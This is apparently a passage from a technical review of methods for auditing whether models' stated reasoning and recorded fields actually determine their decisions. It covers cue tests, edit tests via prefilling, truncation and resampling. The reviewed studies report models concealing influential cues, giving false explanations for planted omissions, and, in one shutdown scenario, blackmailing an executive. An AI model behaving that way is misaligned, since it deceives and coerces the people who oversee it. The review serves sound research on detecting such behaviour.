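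Young tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered every question without a cue. It then answered again with a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, that pointed to a particular wrong option. Young counted the cue as influential if the model switched to that option, and then checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the cue. Young put the cue in the input, while other tests insert it into the reasoning trace.

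Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning had relied on the cue. For comparison, Young used a second method, which accepted any reasoning that matched a list of phrases about the cue and sent the rest to three other models. The results for the five written cues were:

| Cue | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, by Sonnet's judgment | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
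| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

With Sonnet as the judge, the overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of active parameters, a measure of a model's size, explained little of the variation.

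The two methods disagree most about the professor cue. Under the phrase list, a model acknowledges the cue if it writes "the professor believes the answer is B, but let me work it out." If the model then gives a chemical argument for B, a stricter judge may find that it has hidden its real reason. Neither percentage is very informative until the auditor has decided what counts as an acknowledgment.

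It is hard to say whether newer models are more open about what influences their answers. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of influential cues in Young's test, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported, but Young worded the cues more explicitly and classified the answers differently, and the provider may have updated the model.

The low figure for the model's supposed earlier answer needs particular caution. That cue changed only 650 of 5,976 answers, about 11%. Young ran each question once without the cue and once with it, so some of those changes may have been ordinary variation that happened to land on the suggested option. In those cases, the cue had no influence for the model to acknowledge. Repeated runs without the cue, like the ones Kim and colleagues used, would show how many such changes to expect.

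The result of an audit also depends on which text the auditor reads. A rough keyword search found acknowledgments of the cue in about 87.5% of the models' thinking passages but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, though a final answer may also omit it because the answer is short. In either case, someone who reads only the final answer will not learn about the cue.

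The expense checker's four fields leave no room to mention a cue. An auditor can still test for a cue's influence by adding a line to the claim, such as "the finance director is keen to see this paid". The claims should be ones the rule rejects, because on a valid claim the line and the rule both favour approval. If the checker approves claims it rejected without the line, checking the fields and recomputing C will show which step the line affected.

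## Editing structured fields to see whether the decision changes

An edit test checks whether the written fields affect the decision by changing a field and leaving the claim alone. Adding a line to the claim can't test this separately, because it changes what the checker reads before it fills in any fields. Somov and colleagues built a protocol for edit tests in which every edit has one correct result.

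### The protocol

1. Choose a task in which C fixes the output for every set of field values.
2. Give the model the input x, and let it write its fields m and its output y.
3. Change one or more fields, which turns m into m*.
4. Compute C(m*), the output that the edited fields require.
5. Give the model the same input again with the edited fields in place, and let it write only a new output, y*.
6. Compare y* with C(m*).

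In step 5, the software puts the edited fields into the model's own response, up to the label for the final answer, and the model continues from there. Developers call this *prefilling*. The model reads the edited fields as text it has already written and cannot revise or comment on them before it answers.

The checker wrote "yes" in four fields and approved the $180 hotel bill. The auditor changes the "manager approved" field to "no" and leaves everything else unchanged, including the manager's approval on file. The declared rule C now requires a rejection. If the checker still writes "approve", its decision did not follow the edited field.

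F_ID, the share of outputs that agree with the fields as first written, covers only step 2. The stricter measure also requires agreement after the edit:

F_Strong = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ and C(mᵢ*) = yᵢ*]

Suppose an auditor runs the protocol on 100 expense claims. The output agrees with the fields in 90 claims before the edit, and in 65 both before and after it, so F_ID is 0.90 and F_Strong is 0.65. In the 25 claims that make up the difference, code that recomputed C would have passed the original record, but the decision did not change as it should have when the field changed.

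The gap can't be larger than F_ID, so a model that is rarely consistent to begin with will have a small gap however badly it handles edits. It helps to look at the ratio as well, which here shows that 65/90 = 72% of the claims that started out consistent stayed consistent.

### Choosing an edit that matters

Many edits test nothing because the declared procedure gives the same decision with or without them. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an application that requires both residency and employment. Changing the judgment about residency reverses the decision only if the applicant has a job, since the application otherwise fails either way.

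The expense rule has the same property to a greater degree. There are 16 combinations of field values and four fields to flip in each, so there are 64 possible single-field edits. Only eight change the decision C requires. Four of these change one field to "no" in a record where all four were "yes", and the other four change the only "no" in a record to "yes". A checker that followed C on the original record and then repeated that decision after every edit would agree with C on the other 56, for a score of 87.5%.

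An auditor should therefore score the eight decisive edits separately. The others are useful as controls. If a claim has two noes and the auditor changes one to "yes", the checker should still reject the claim. A checker that switches to "approve" is reacting to the edit without applying the rule.

### Four tasks and twelve models

Somov and colleagues used four existing datasets:

| Task | Fields | Edit | Cases |
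|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers (RiceChem) | 6–8 true/false rubric items | Flip items | 1,233 |
| Fact-checking (AVeriTeC) | Yes/no answers to 1–7 questions about a claim | Flip answers | 178 |
| Checking a statement against a table (TabFact) | A query in a small formal language | Swap columns or operators | 1,252 |
| Tracing a short Python function (CRUXEval) | The variables' values over 3–15 steps | Change a value | 788 |

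The twelve models came from the Qwen 3, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families and ranged from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. Somov and colleagues put the average gap at around 18 to 23 points on every task except table checking. Averaging their published scores over all twelve models gives nearly the same range:

| Task | F_ID | F_Strong | Gap | Consistent cases that stayed consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
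| Chemistry grading | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Fact-checking | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 65% |
| Table checking | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 75% |
| Code tracing | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 49% |

Table checking has by far the smallest gap, but mainly because the models' verdicts matched their own queries only 29% of the time. The verdicts matched the edited queries more often (48%), possibly because many of the models' own queries were faulty, while the supplied ones would run. In cases where the verdict matched the original query, the models handled edits about as well as they did in chemistry.

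Some of the scores are too low to reflect reasoning. Llama-3.2 3B scored 0.00 on table checking both before and after the edits, although guessing "true" or "false" at random would match a valid query about half the time. The software extracted fields and answers by simple pattern matching, so the model probably wrote records that the software couldn't read. An auditor should count unreadable records separately, or they will look like decisions that ignored the fields.

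### When the model can do without its fields

On code tracing, the largest Qwen model had the highest F_ID of the twelve, 0.74, but an F_Strong of only 0.16. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model dropped from an F_ID of 0.66 to an F_Strong of 0.24 on the same task, but only from 0.85 to 0.75 in chemistry.

Somov and colleagues attribute the contrast to whether a model can find the answer without its fields. In one of their code examples, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace records the intermediate value y = 4, and the function returns 8. If the auditor changes the trace to y = 7, the required output becomes 14. But the function and the input are still in the prompt, and a model that is good at reading code can get 8 from them directly. A better model needs the trace less, so changing the trace may affect its output less.

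Without a checklist, the models gave the right chemistry grade only 27% of the time on average, compared with 82% for fact-checking verdicts. Chemistry grades are harder because they depend on how many rubric items the answer satisfied, which the model records in the checklist.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The tasks differ in many other ways, and Somov and colleagues don't report accuracy without a trace for code tracing, the task where the explanation matters most. On code tracing, Llama-3.1 70B scored 0.60 before the edits and 0.43 on F_Strong, so a fairly capable model doesn't necessarily abandon its trace.

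Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) provide more direct support in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*. They trained a small Qwen model (1.5 billion parameters) to do long multiplication and to find the best path through a grid of numbers. The model needed its written intermediate results, and without them it began to struggle at three-digit multiplication. They then randomly replaced one intermediate number. When they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 in the multiplication of 8,493 by 7, the model wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451, as the altered carry implied.

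The edits failed more often in multiplication than in the grid problem, and the largest group of failures involved easy steps, usually multiplying by 0 or 1. In one case, the model had to multiply 7,967 by 1, and the edit changed a carry from 0 to 9. The model copied 7,967 and ignored the carry. So a model can carry out some steps of a procedure as written and skip others. Jia and Mu (2026) found a similar pattern in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, where models followed edits to prose reasoning more often on tasks they found hard.

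The risk that an expense checker will decide without using its written answers is greatest when the claim makes the decision obvious. A strong model can easily read four yes/no facts directly from a tidy claim form, so it may not need what it wrote about them.

### Correcting a wrong field and corrupting a right one

Somov and colleagues made two kinds of edit. When the model had filled in its fields correctly, they corrupted the fields so that C required a different output. When it had made a mistake, they replaced its fields with the correct ones.

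Two examples come from grading students' answers about why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom. The grade should equal the number of checklist items marked "true". For one answer, Qwen-3 8B correctly marked seven items "true" and gave a 7. When the researchers changed one "true" to "false", the model gave a 6. For another answer, the model marked four items "true" but gave a 6. The correct checklist had only two true items, and when the researchers supplied it, the model gave a 2. Although the model followed the correction, F_Strong counts this case as a failure because the original grade did not match the original fields.

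Most models followed corruptions more often than corrections. The difference was clearest in chemistry and table checking, and smallest in fact-checking. Somov and colleagues conclude that editing a record makes a right answer wrong more easily than it makes a wrong answer right.

A model that ignores its fields and works out the true answer from the input will seem to follow every correction, because the corrected fields require that same answer. It will also fail to follow every corruption. The models mostly did the reverse, so solving the task from the input can't be the main reason they failed edits on those tasks.

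But the two kinds of edit also involved different cases. The researchers could correct a record only where the model had made a mistake, and those cases were probably harder. Suppose an employee files a claim on day 41, and the expense checker misreads the date and enters "yes" under "filed within 30 days". The auditor changes the entry to "no". When the checker rereads the claim to decide, it may well misread the date again, so the corrected field appears to conflict with the claim. A fairer comparison would give the model both a correct and a corrupted record for the same claim, regardless of what it first wrote.

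The difference matters in practice because the models followed corrections less often, and people usually edit records to correct them, as when a teacher fixes a rubric item.

### Stronger instructions and preference training

The standard prompt did not warn the models that anyone might alter their fields. Somov and colleagues tried two additions to it. The milder one told the models that the fields might have changed and that they took priority over the rest of the prompt. The stronger one told them to treat the fields as the ultimate truth, even against common sense.

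The stronger wording had inconsistent effects. Qwen-3 8B's F_Strong rose from 0.52 to 0.63 in chemistry and fell from 0.31 to 0.21 in fact-checking, while Llama-3.1 8B's fell from 0.27 to 0.17 in chemistry and rose from 0.26 to 0.35 in fact-checking. Somov and colleagues conclude that instructions help only a little.

Their full results are more encouraging for some of the larger models. In fact-checking, the stronger wording raised F_Strong from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen-3 32B and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1 70B. Qwen's gap shrank from 35 points to 8. The model could evidently follow edited answers, and much of its original gap came from uncertainty about whether to rely on the answers or the evidence. But its accuracy before any edit fell from 0.72 to 0.58, so the company would have to decide whether that control was worth the extra mistakes. On code tracing, the largest Qwen model's F_Strong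 stayed at about 0.15 under every prompt.

The researchers also trained the two 8-billion-parameter models with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which shows a model pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely. In each pair, the preferred response followed the edited fields and the other kept the original answer. For Qwen-3 8B, the scores before and after training were:

| Task | F_ID | F_Strong | Consistent cases that stayed consistent |
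|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 0.63 → 0.86 | 0.52 → 0.73 | 83% → 85% |
| Fact-checking | 0.72 → 0.93 | 0.31 → 0.29 | 43% → 31% |
| Table checking | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.19 → 0.26 | 68% → 79% |
| Code tracing | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.37 | 55% → 62% |

In chemistry, nearly all of the rise in F_Strong came from better agreement before the edit, and the gap widened slightly, from 11 points to 13. Training seems to have taught the model to add up its rubric more reliably, which is useful but isn't what the response pairs were for. Somov and colleagues nonetheless describe the result as a substantial improvement in following edits.

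In fact-checking, accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.92 and F_ID rose to 0.93, while F_Strong stayed near 0.3. An auditor who measured only accuracy and consistency would have reported a large improvement, even though the model was no more likely to change its verdict when someone changed its answers.

Llama-3.1 8B improved most on code tracing, from 0.22 to an average of 0.34 over three training runs. The standard deviation across those runs was 0.14, so this is weak evidence of any improvement.

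### Other reasons for failing an edit

A model can fail the test without bypassing its fields. When the auditor changes "manager approved" to "no" on the hotel claim, the new entry is false, because the file contains the approval. A careful human clerk who found that entry might well approve the bill anyway. Every corruption in the protocol creates a similar conflict between a field and the file, and the standard prompt doesn't specify which the model should follow.

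Models sometimes override text that they believe to be false. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair used the same template, but one made a claim the models agreed with and the other made a conflicting claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised 66.7% of the conflicting documents faithfully, 32.3 percentage points lower than for the documents it agreed with. The difference was 26.1 points for Llama-3.1 70B and only 7.2 for the 8B version. When the models held no firm belief about a subject, they summarised nearly all the documents faithfully.

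Summarising a document isn't the same as applying a rule to fields, but the pattern suggests that the auditor can improve the edit test by changing a field the model can't check. For example, if the finance system supplies the manager's approval and the claim file doesn't mention it, neither "yes" nor "no" conflicts with anything in the prompt. If the model still ignores the field, conflicting information is a less likely explanation.

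Bad arithmetic can lower F_Strong, just as it can lower F_ID. The protocol requires the model to answer immediately after the edited fields. Adding up eight rubric items this way is fairly easy, but finishing a computer program from an altered value partway through may not be. The wrong answer can help the auditor distinguish a calculation error from a failure to respond to the edit. Suppose the original grade was 7 and the edited checklist requires a 6. A model that answers 7 has probably kept its old grade, while a model that answers 5 has responded to the edit and miscounted. F_Strong treats both as the same failure. When there are only two possible verdicts, as in fact-checking, the auditor can't make this distinction.

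In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) had models follow chains of two to six links through a list of facts about made-up words and write down the word they reached at each step. The researchers then replaced one of these words, deleted everything after it, and let the model write the remaining steps. Qwen3-4B's final answer changed to the one the edit implied in 88.2% of 873 cases, and Qwen3-1.7B's did so in 67.6%. The models usually followed the edited word even though it contradicted a fact in the prompt.

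In Somov and colleagues' code-tracing task, by contrast, the Qwen model of the same size (4 billion parameters) stayed consistent in only a third of the cases that started out consistent. The lookup task was simpler and gave the model room to work after the edit, so its result suggests that the model failed some code-tracing cases because it had to compute too much at once. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also warn that text edits can overstate how much a model relies on its steps. Fewer answers changed when they altered the model's internal activations at the same steps instead of the text.

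The model may also not know the rule. Somov and colleagues' chemistry instructions define the grade as the number of true items. Their fact-checking instructions call for a verdict based on the checklist but don't specify how to combine the answers, so the model has to infer this from a few worked examples. If a claim has five supporting questions and the auditor flips one answer, a model could reasonably conclude that the other four still support the claim. Before running edit tests, an auditor should put C in the prompt and check that the model can apply it to fields with no claim attached.

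A manager who wants to override the checker by editing a field can count every refusal to follow the edit as a failure, whatever the reason. But a refusal is weaker evidence about how the checker reached its original decision, because a model that refuses to follow a false entry may still have relied on the true one.

Even a perfect F_Strong would not rule out false entries that the checker had made to suit a decision it already favoured.

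### Changing the rule instead of the field

An auditor can avoid false entries by changing C instead of the fields. Suppose the company tells the checker that claims no longer need a manager's approval. A bill with three yeses and a "no" under "manager approved" should now pass.

In *EDIT*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested exam graders built on Qwen3-8B by changing the mark scheme in ways that let them compute the new correct score. They then divided the change in the grader's score by the change the new scheme required. A ratio of 1 means the grader followed the new scheme exactly. If an answer's mark should rise from 3 to 6 and the grader raises it only to 4, the ratio is 1/3.

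The graders adjusted their scores well when Wu and colleagues shifted the marks attached to each level of answer. The untrained model's ratio was off by 0.09 on average. When the researchers rescaled the total number of points, the untrained model's ratio was off by 0.73, and even the best specially trained grader's was off by 0.50. Wu and colleagues think the graders were anchored to absolute numbers of points. The researchers measured these errors only on scores above zero, because a score of zero stays the same under every edit.

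A grader could fail this test while relying heavily on its written fields, if it combined them by the old rule. It could also pass without using the fields, by applying the new scheme directly to the student's answer. Running both rule edits and field edits therefore lets an auditor tell whether the grader fails to use its fields or its instructions.

### Testing newer models

Somov and colleagues tested only open models, mostly of moderate size, because the protocol requires full control over the model's response. They switched off Qwen's built-in reasoning mode to make the comparison fair. They also needed datasets with a known rule and known correct fields, which many real procedures lack. Their figures may not apply to a current commercial model that reasons at length before it answers.

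The follow-up experiments have covered parts of the question on other tasks, but mostly with small Qwen models. Some newer commercial models do not allow prefilling, so the original protocol cannot be repeated on them. According to Anthropic's API documentation, Claude models without this feature return an error if a request ends in a partly written response.

Even where prefilling works, a newer model may resist the inserted text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 questions on which it had a stable preference, such as whether it would choose indie or blockbuster games, and inserted reasoning for the opposite choice into its response. The model moved away from the inserted position in 48.6% of cases, often without identifying the text as inserted. A model that resists an edited field in this way fails the edit test, even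 if it would have relied on a field it had written itself.

An auditor can get around the ban on prefilling by putting the edited record in the request and asking the model to decide from it. The record is then presented as input from someone else, so the test measures whether the model follows a record it receives. This resembles a manager correcting a field and sending the claim back, but it is weaker evidence about how the checker used the fields in its original decision.

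## Editing free-text reasoning to see whether the answer changes

When a model explains its decision in prose, an auditor can still edit the explanation and ask for the decision again, but no longer has a function C that gives the correct result of the edit. Suppose the expense checker writes that the stay was 17 days ago, the bill is under the limit, the manager has approved it, and the claim can be paid. If the auditor changes "17 days" to "41 days", the claim should be rejected under the company's 30-day rule. But if the checker had written only that the claim "looks reasonable on balance", the auditor would have to judge what the decision should be after an edit.

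Some researchers choose tasks such as arithmetic, where the edited reasoning implies a specific answer. Others have a second model write an argument for a particular wrong answer. Many only record whether the answer changed. A change shows that the text had some effect, but not that it had the effect a reader would expect.

*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) requires a fair edit to change only one claim and not reveal the expected answer. Changing the checker's last sentence to "the claim must be rejected" would reveal the answer, because the checker could copy the verdict. Edits that break these rules don't count against the model, and by default the method gives no score for counterfactual support if fewer than two valid edits remain.

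### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

Most of the basic operations come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had a 175-billion-parameter model answer eight sets of multiple-choice questions, usually with about four sentences of reasoning, and then altered the reasoning in four ways:

- *Truncation* keeps only the first few sentences and asks for the answer at once.
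- *Error insertion* replaces one sentence with a mistaken version, and the model continues from there.
- *Paraphrase* rewords the beginning, using a model that has not seen the question.
- *Filler* replaces the reasoning with rows of dots.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The test counts this as a changed answer, although 7.2% was closer to 6%. So the edited reasoning may not support the changed answer.

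Lanham and colleagues summarised each test by the area over a curve, which is roughly the average share of answers that differ from the original across all the points where they cut or corrupted the text:

| Questions | Truncation | Error insertion | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
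| Mixed exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model hardly needed its reasoning for easy science questions because it could already answer them. On the logic problems, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so an auditor can't use the gain in accuracy to estimate how much a model relies on its written reasoning. On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's.

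Filler did not raise accuracy, and paraphrasing left it almost unchanged. The benefit of reasoning therefore did not seem to come just from extra computing time or from information hidden in the choice of words. Lanham and colleagues caution that they had no independent knowledge of how the model reached its answers, so they could not check whether any of the tests measured faithfulness correctly.

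Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, truncated the reasoning of four models on two sets of mathematics problems. They took traces that had led to correct answers, ended the thinking passage after each step, and made the model answer immediately. On average, the models still answered correctly without the last 61–93% of their steps, depending on the model and the problem set. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the traces. The researchers always kept at least one step, so the models may have been able to solve some of these problems with no written reasoning.

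Zhai and colleagues distinguish a step that the model no longer needs from one that served no purpose. If the expense checker adds up a hotel bill correctly and then checks the total, deleting the check won't change the decision, but the check would have mattered if the total had been wrong.

### Deleting one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time and asking for the answer again. They call the share of deletions that change the answer *necessity*. They also gave the model each sentence on its own, and call the share of these sentences from which it still reached the answer *sufficiency*. Their score combines the two:

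score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

| Model and task | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, sentiment of reviews | 0.1% | 98.2% | 0.000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, school mathematics | 4.8% | 88.7% | 0.005 |
| Kimi-K2.5, school mathematics | 1.4% | 90.9% | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, school mathematics | 91.3% | 5.7% | 0.861 |
| o4-mini, sentiment of reviews | 88.3% | 1.6% | 0.869 |

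A score near zero counts as a failure, and Basu and Chakraborty divide such failures into two kinds. In both, single steps don't matter. They call the reasoning "decorative" if writing it out doesn't improve accuracy much, and "scaffolding" if accuracy depends on it. Kimi-K2.5 is the clearest case of scaffolding, because it solved 2% of the mathematics problems without written reasoning and 96% with it.

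The details of the tests weaken these results. In one of the paper's examples, Claude writes eleven steps about a medical case, and the last one names the diagnosis and the answer. Deleting the third step leaves the last one in place, so the model can copy the answer from it. The published prompt for the sufficiency test on reviews also includes the review itself, so a model can judge the review directly and appear to have needed only one sentence of reasoning.

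The o4-mini result looks wrong for a different reason. A review is either positive or negative, so a model that guessed would match its original answer about half the time. Given the review and a sentence of its own reasoning, o4-mini was recorded as matching its original answer in only 1.6% of cases. The software probably failed to read many of its replies and counted them as changed answers. Basu and Chakraborty found a similar fault when Claude sorted news articles by topic. A parser had misread Claude's answers, and correcting it reduced the measured necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

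Even a flawless deletion test can miss redundant reasons. Suppose a claim is late and has no receipt, and the checker's reasoning mentions both problems. If the auditor deletes either reason, the other still justifies a rejection. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes the general case, in which two parts play the same role, only one is necessary, and removing them one at a time gives each an importance of zero.

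The *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory, avoids this by averaging a part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added. In the example, whichever reason is added first produces the rejection and the second adds nothing, so each gets a value of 1/2. But the calculation requires a result for every subset of steps, so a ten-step trace needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. An auditor can get much of the benefit with fewer versions by deleting together all the sentences that support the same conclusion.

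Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that they can't rule out redundancy, but they consider it less likely because a model that can answer from any single sentence does not seem to be combining several. Their sufficiency test gives that argument little support when the original question remains in the prompt. A low necessity score is therefore weak evidence of decorative reasoning unless the auditor has also tried deleting groups of steps.

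### Asking for two answers

If an auditor plants an error in a model's reasoning and the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the reasoning or noticed the error. In *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, Saffarini required the model to give two answers for each corrupted trace, one that followed from the corrupted reasoning and one that it worked out from scratch. This was meant to separate following the text from answering independently.

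Suppose a model reasons that 8 boxes of 12 make 96 items, and removing 6 leaves 90. The auditor changes 96 to 86. A model that answers 80 first and 90 second can follow the altered text, but its second answer contradicts it. A model that answers 90 both times did not follow the text even when asked to.

In the 2026 audit, Saffarini tested eleven models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 30 problems and corrupted their reasoning on each problem in four ways: an arithmetic error, a reversed piece of logic, a swapped fact, and a deleted step. The models followed the corrupted reasoning in 56.1% of the 1,320 trials. The newest models did so in 67–69% of trials, older ones in 50–59%, and the smallest in 35–42%.

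These figures measure how well a model can work from a given text when told to, which probably explains why the newer models did better. They are weaker evidence of whether the model's original answer came from its reasoning. Saffarini's *Decorative Chain-of-Thought* reports a more relevant figure from the same experiment. In about a fifth of trials, the model's answer stayed the same after the corruption, although the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning on demand. But if the model worked out the unchanged answer from scratch, that result may only show that it obeyed the second request.

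Saffarini also asked the models whether the corrupted traces contained an error. They said so in only 4.1% of cases with a hint and 1.5% without one. When the traces came in a fixed "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3" template, the apparent detection rate rose above 95%, because the models could pass by matching text. Saffarini recommends using the model's own multi-paragraph reasoning instead of a template.

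### When a model recovers from the error

A test that treats every unchanged answer as a failure will wrongly penalise an expense checker that detects a planted error and corrects it.

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) applies such a test to an agent built on GPT-4o. The test replaces the first step of the agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and lets the agent continue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rates the similarity S of the original and new answers from 0 to 1, and the faithfulness score is 1 − S. A run counts as a violation if S exceeds a threshold and the contradiction was strong enough that the answer should have changed.

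Khanzadeh reported violation rates of 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. In one case, Khanzadeh inserted a denial that humans cause global warming, and the agent still gave essentially its original answer. Khanzadeh says the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its prior knowledge, but counts this as unfaithful. The high rates for factual questions therefore partly measure resistance to false statements.

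The reported rates also warrant caution. The paper describes a set of 500 questions but bases its overall rate of 76.7% on 30 traces. The three separate rates can't all come from those 30, because a rate that rounds to 96% requires at least 23 traces and one that rounds to 92% requires at least 12.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, distinguish between open and silent corrections. For each of 7,186 problems, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a particular wrong answer. The researchers placed it at the start of the model's thinking passage and let the model continue. They scored only cases in which the planted argument opposed the model's original position. A model had to meet two conditions:

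- *Stance consistency*: the reasoning, any explanation and the answer support the same position, or the model identifies what was wrong before changing position. This must hold both with and without the planted argument.
- *Causal influence*: the planted argument changes the position that the model's own reasoning takes, or changes the answer.

Suppose the planted text argues that a bill exceeds the limit. If the checker continues as though this were true and then approves the bill without comment, it fails the first condition. If it points out the mistake and then approves the bill, it passes the first condition but fails the second under *RFEval*'s published formula, because it has returned to its original reasoning and answer.

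Across twelve open models, 49.7% of cases failed. The pass rate ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. Most failures were breaks in consistency after the insertion, so the treatment of open recoveries does not explain most of them. Models did worst on code and mathematics, with pass rates of 24% and 28%, and best on legal questions, with 70%. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to repair an error to finish a calculation, and often does so without saying so, whereas a legal argument can reasonably go either way.

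They also compared models at different stages of training. MiMo-7B's pass rate fell from 60% after training on worked examples to 46% after further training that mainly rewarded correct answers and format. Olmo-3-7B's pass rate fell from 61% to 51%.

### Planting a reason and asking about it

The tests so far change the reasoning and check the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, also asked the model to explain the result. They used 50 requests, each with one item that the models almost always included. For "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century", that item was Einstein.

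The researchers inserted a sentence into the model's thinking passage that told it to leave Einstein out. In the "extreme" version the reason was hatred of humans, and in the "plausible" version it was that pseudoscientific groups and political propaganda had co-opted his name. After the model had written its list, they asked why it hadn't mentioned him. The results were:

| Model | Kept the item: extreme reason | Kept the item: plausible reason | Disclosed the extreme reason | Disclosed the plausible reason |
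|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without an inserted reason, all three models included the expected item more than 99% of the time, so the thinking text affected the lists. When asked why they had omitted the item, the models usually gave another explanation, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. A reply counted as disclosure only if it conveyed the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

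Some of the disclosure rates are probably too low. Hao and colleagues say they asked the follow-up question when the item was missing, but they report 30,000 replies, which is also the total number of lists written after an insertion. The replies therefore seem to include cases where the list still contained the item and the model had no omission to explain. If so, DeepSeek-R1 may have disclosed the plausible reason in up to 63% of real omissions (35.3/56.4). The same correction raises its rate for the extreme reason only to about 7%.

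The experiment shows that a trace can influence an answer even when the model's later explanation doesn't mention that influence. An auditor of the expense checker should therefore keep the original reasoning and not rely on an explanation the model gives after an employee complains. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary reasoning, because the researchers planted a direct order to omit an item, and a model may follow an order more readily than it relies on one of several considerations.

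### Resampling instead of rewriting

A weakness of all these insertions is that the model might never have written the inserted text, so it may ignore an out-of-place sentence even if it would have relied on one of its own. *Resampling* avoids this by cutting the trace at some point and having the model continue from there many times.

For a yes/no decision, the effect of a sentence is

effect = p(yes | text up to and including the sentence) − p(yes | text before it)

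Suppose the checker writes, "The hotel is one we use often." The auditor generates 100 continuations from just before that sentence and 100 from just after it. If the checker approves the claim in 70 of the first set and 90 of the second, the sentence raised the chance of approval by about 20 percentage points.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) used resampling to compare how much different kinds of sentences affected the outcome in a small reasoning model. Sentences that made a plan or dealt with uncertainty had more effect than those that carried out a calculation or recalled a fact.

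*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared resampled sentences with inserted ones. In one scenario, a model acting as a company's AI assistant learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The researchers tried to discourage blackmail by adding sentences that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other traces had little effect. When the researchers instead generated many continuations and selected sentences with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and some eliminated blackmail entirely.

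A model may also restate a deleted idea later, which would hide the idea's importance. Macar and colleagues handled this by resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence made almost no difference to the decision. Plans to use the affair as leverage mattered more. An auditor who only read the traces might well have taken self-preservation as the motive.

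Resampling can also show how reasoning carries an influence it never mentions. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint, but that didn't mention the hint, and copied progressively longer portions of it into a prompt without the hint. The hinted answer became steadily more likely, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The hint had apparently shifted many small choices in the reasoning. An auditor who tested this reasoning would find that it influenced the answer, but would not learn why the model had reasoned that way.

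Macar and colleagues generated 100 continuations for each sentence in their main experiment, which takes too much compute for routine monitoring. Resampling also works only if the auditor can restart the model partway through its reasoning. If the checker writes "the manager has approved this" every time, resampling provides no alternative sentence to compare it with.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, take another approach that doesn't require false text. They first work out which earlier steps logically support each step and the answer. They then measure how much the model's prediction of a step depends on the remaining earlier text. For step a, question q, supporting steps s and full earlier reasoning h, this extra dependence is the average of

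log p(a | q, h) − log p(a | q, s)

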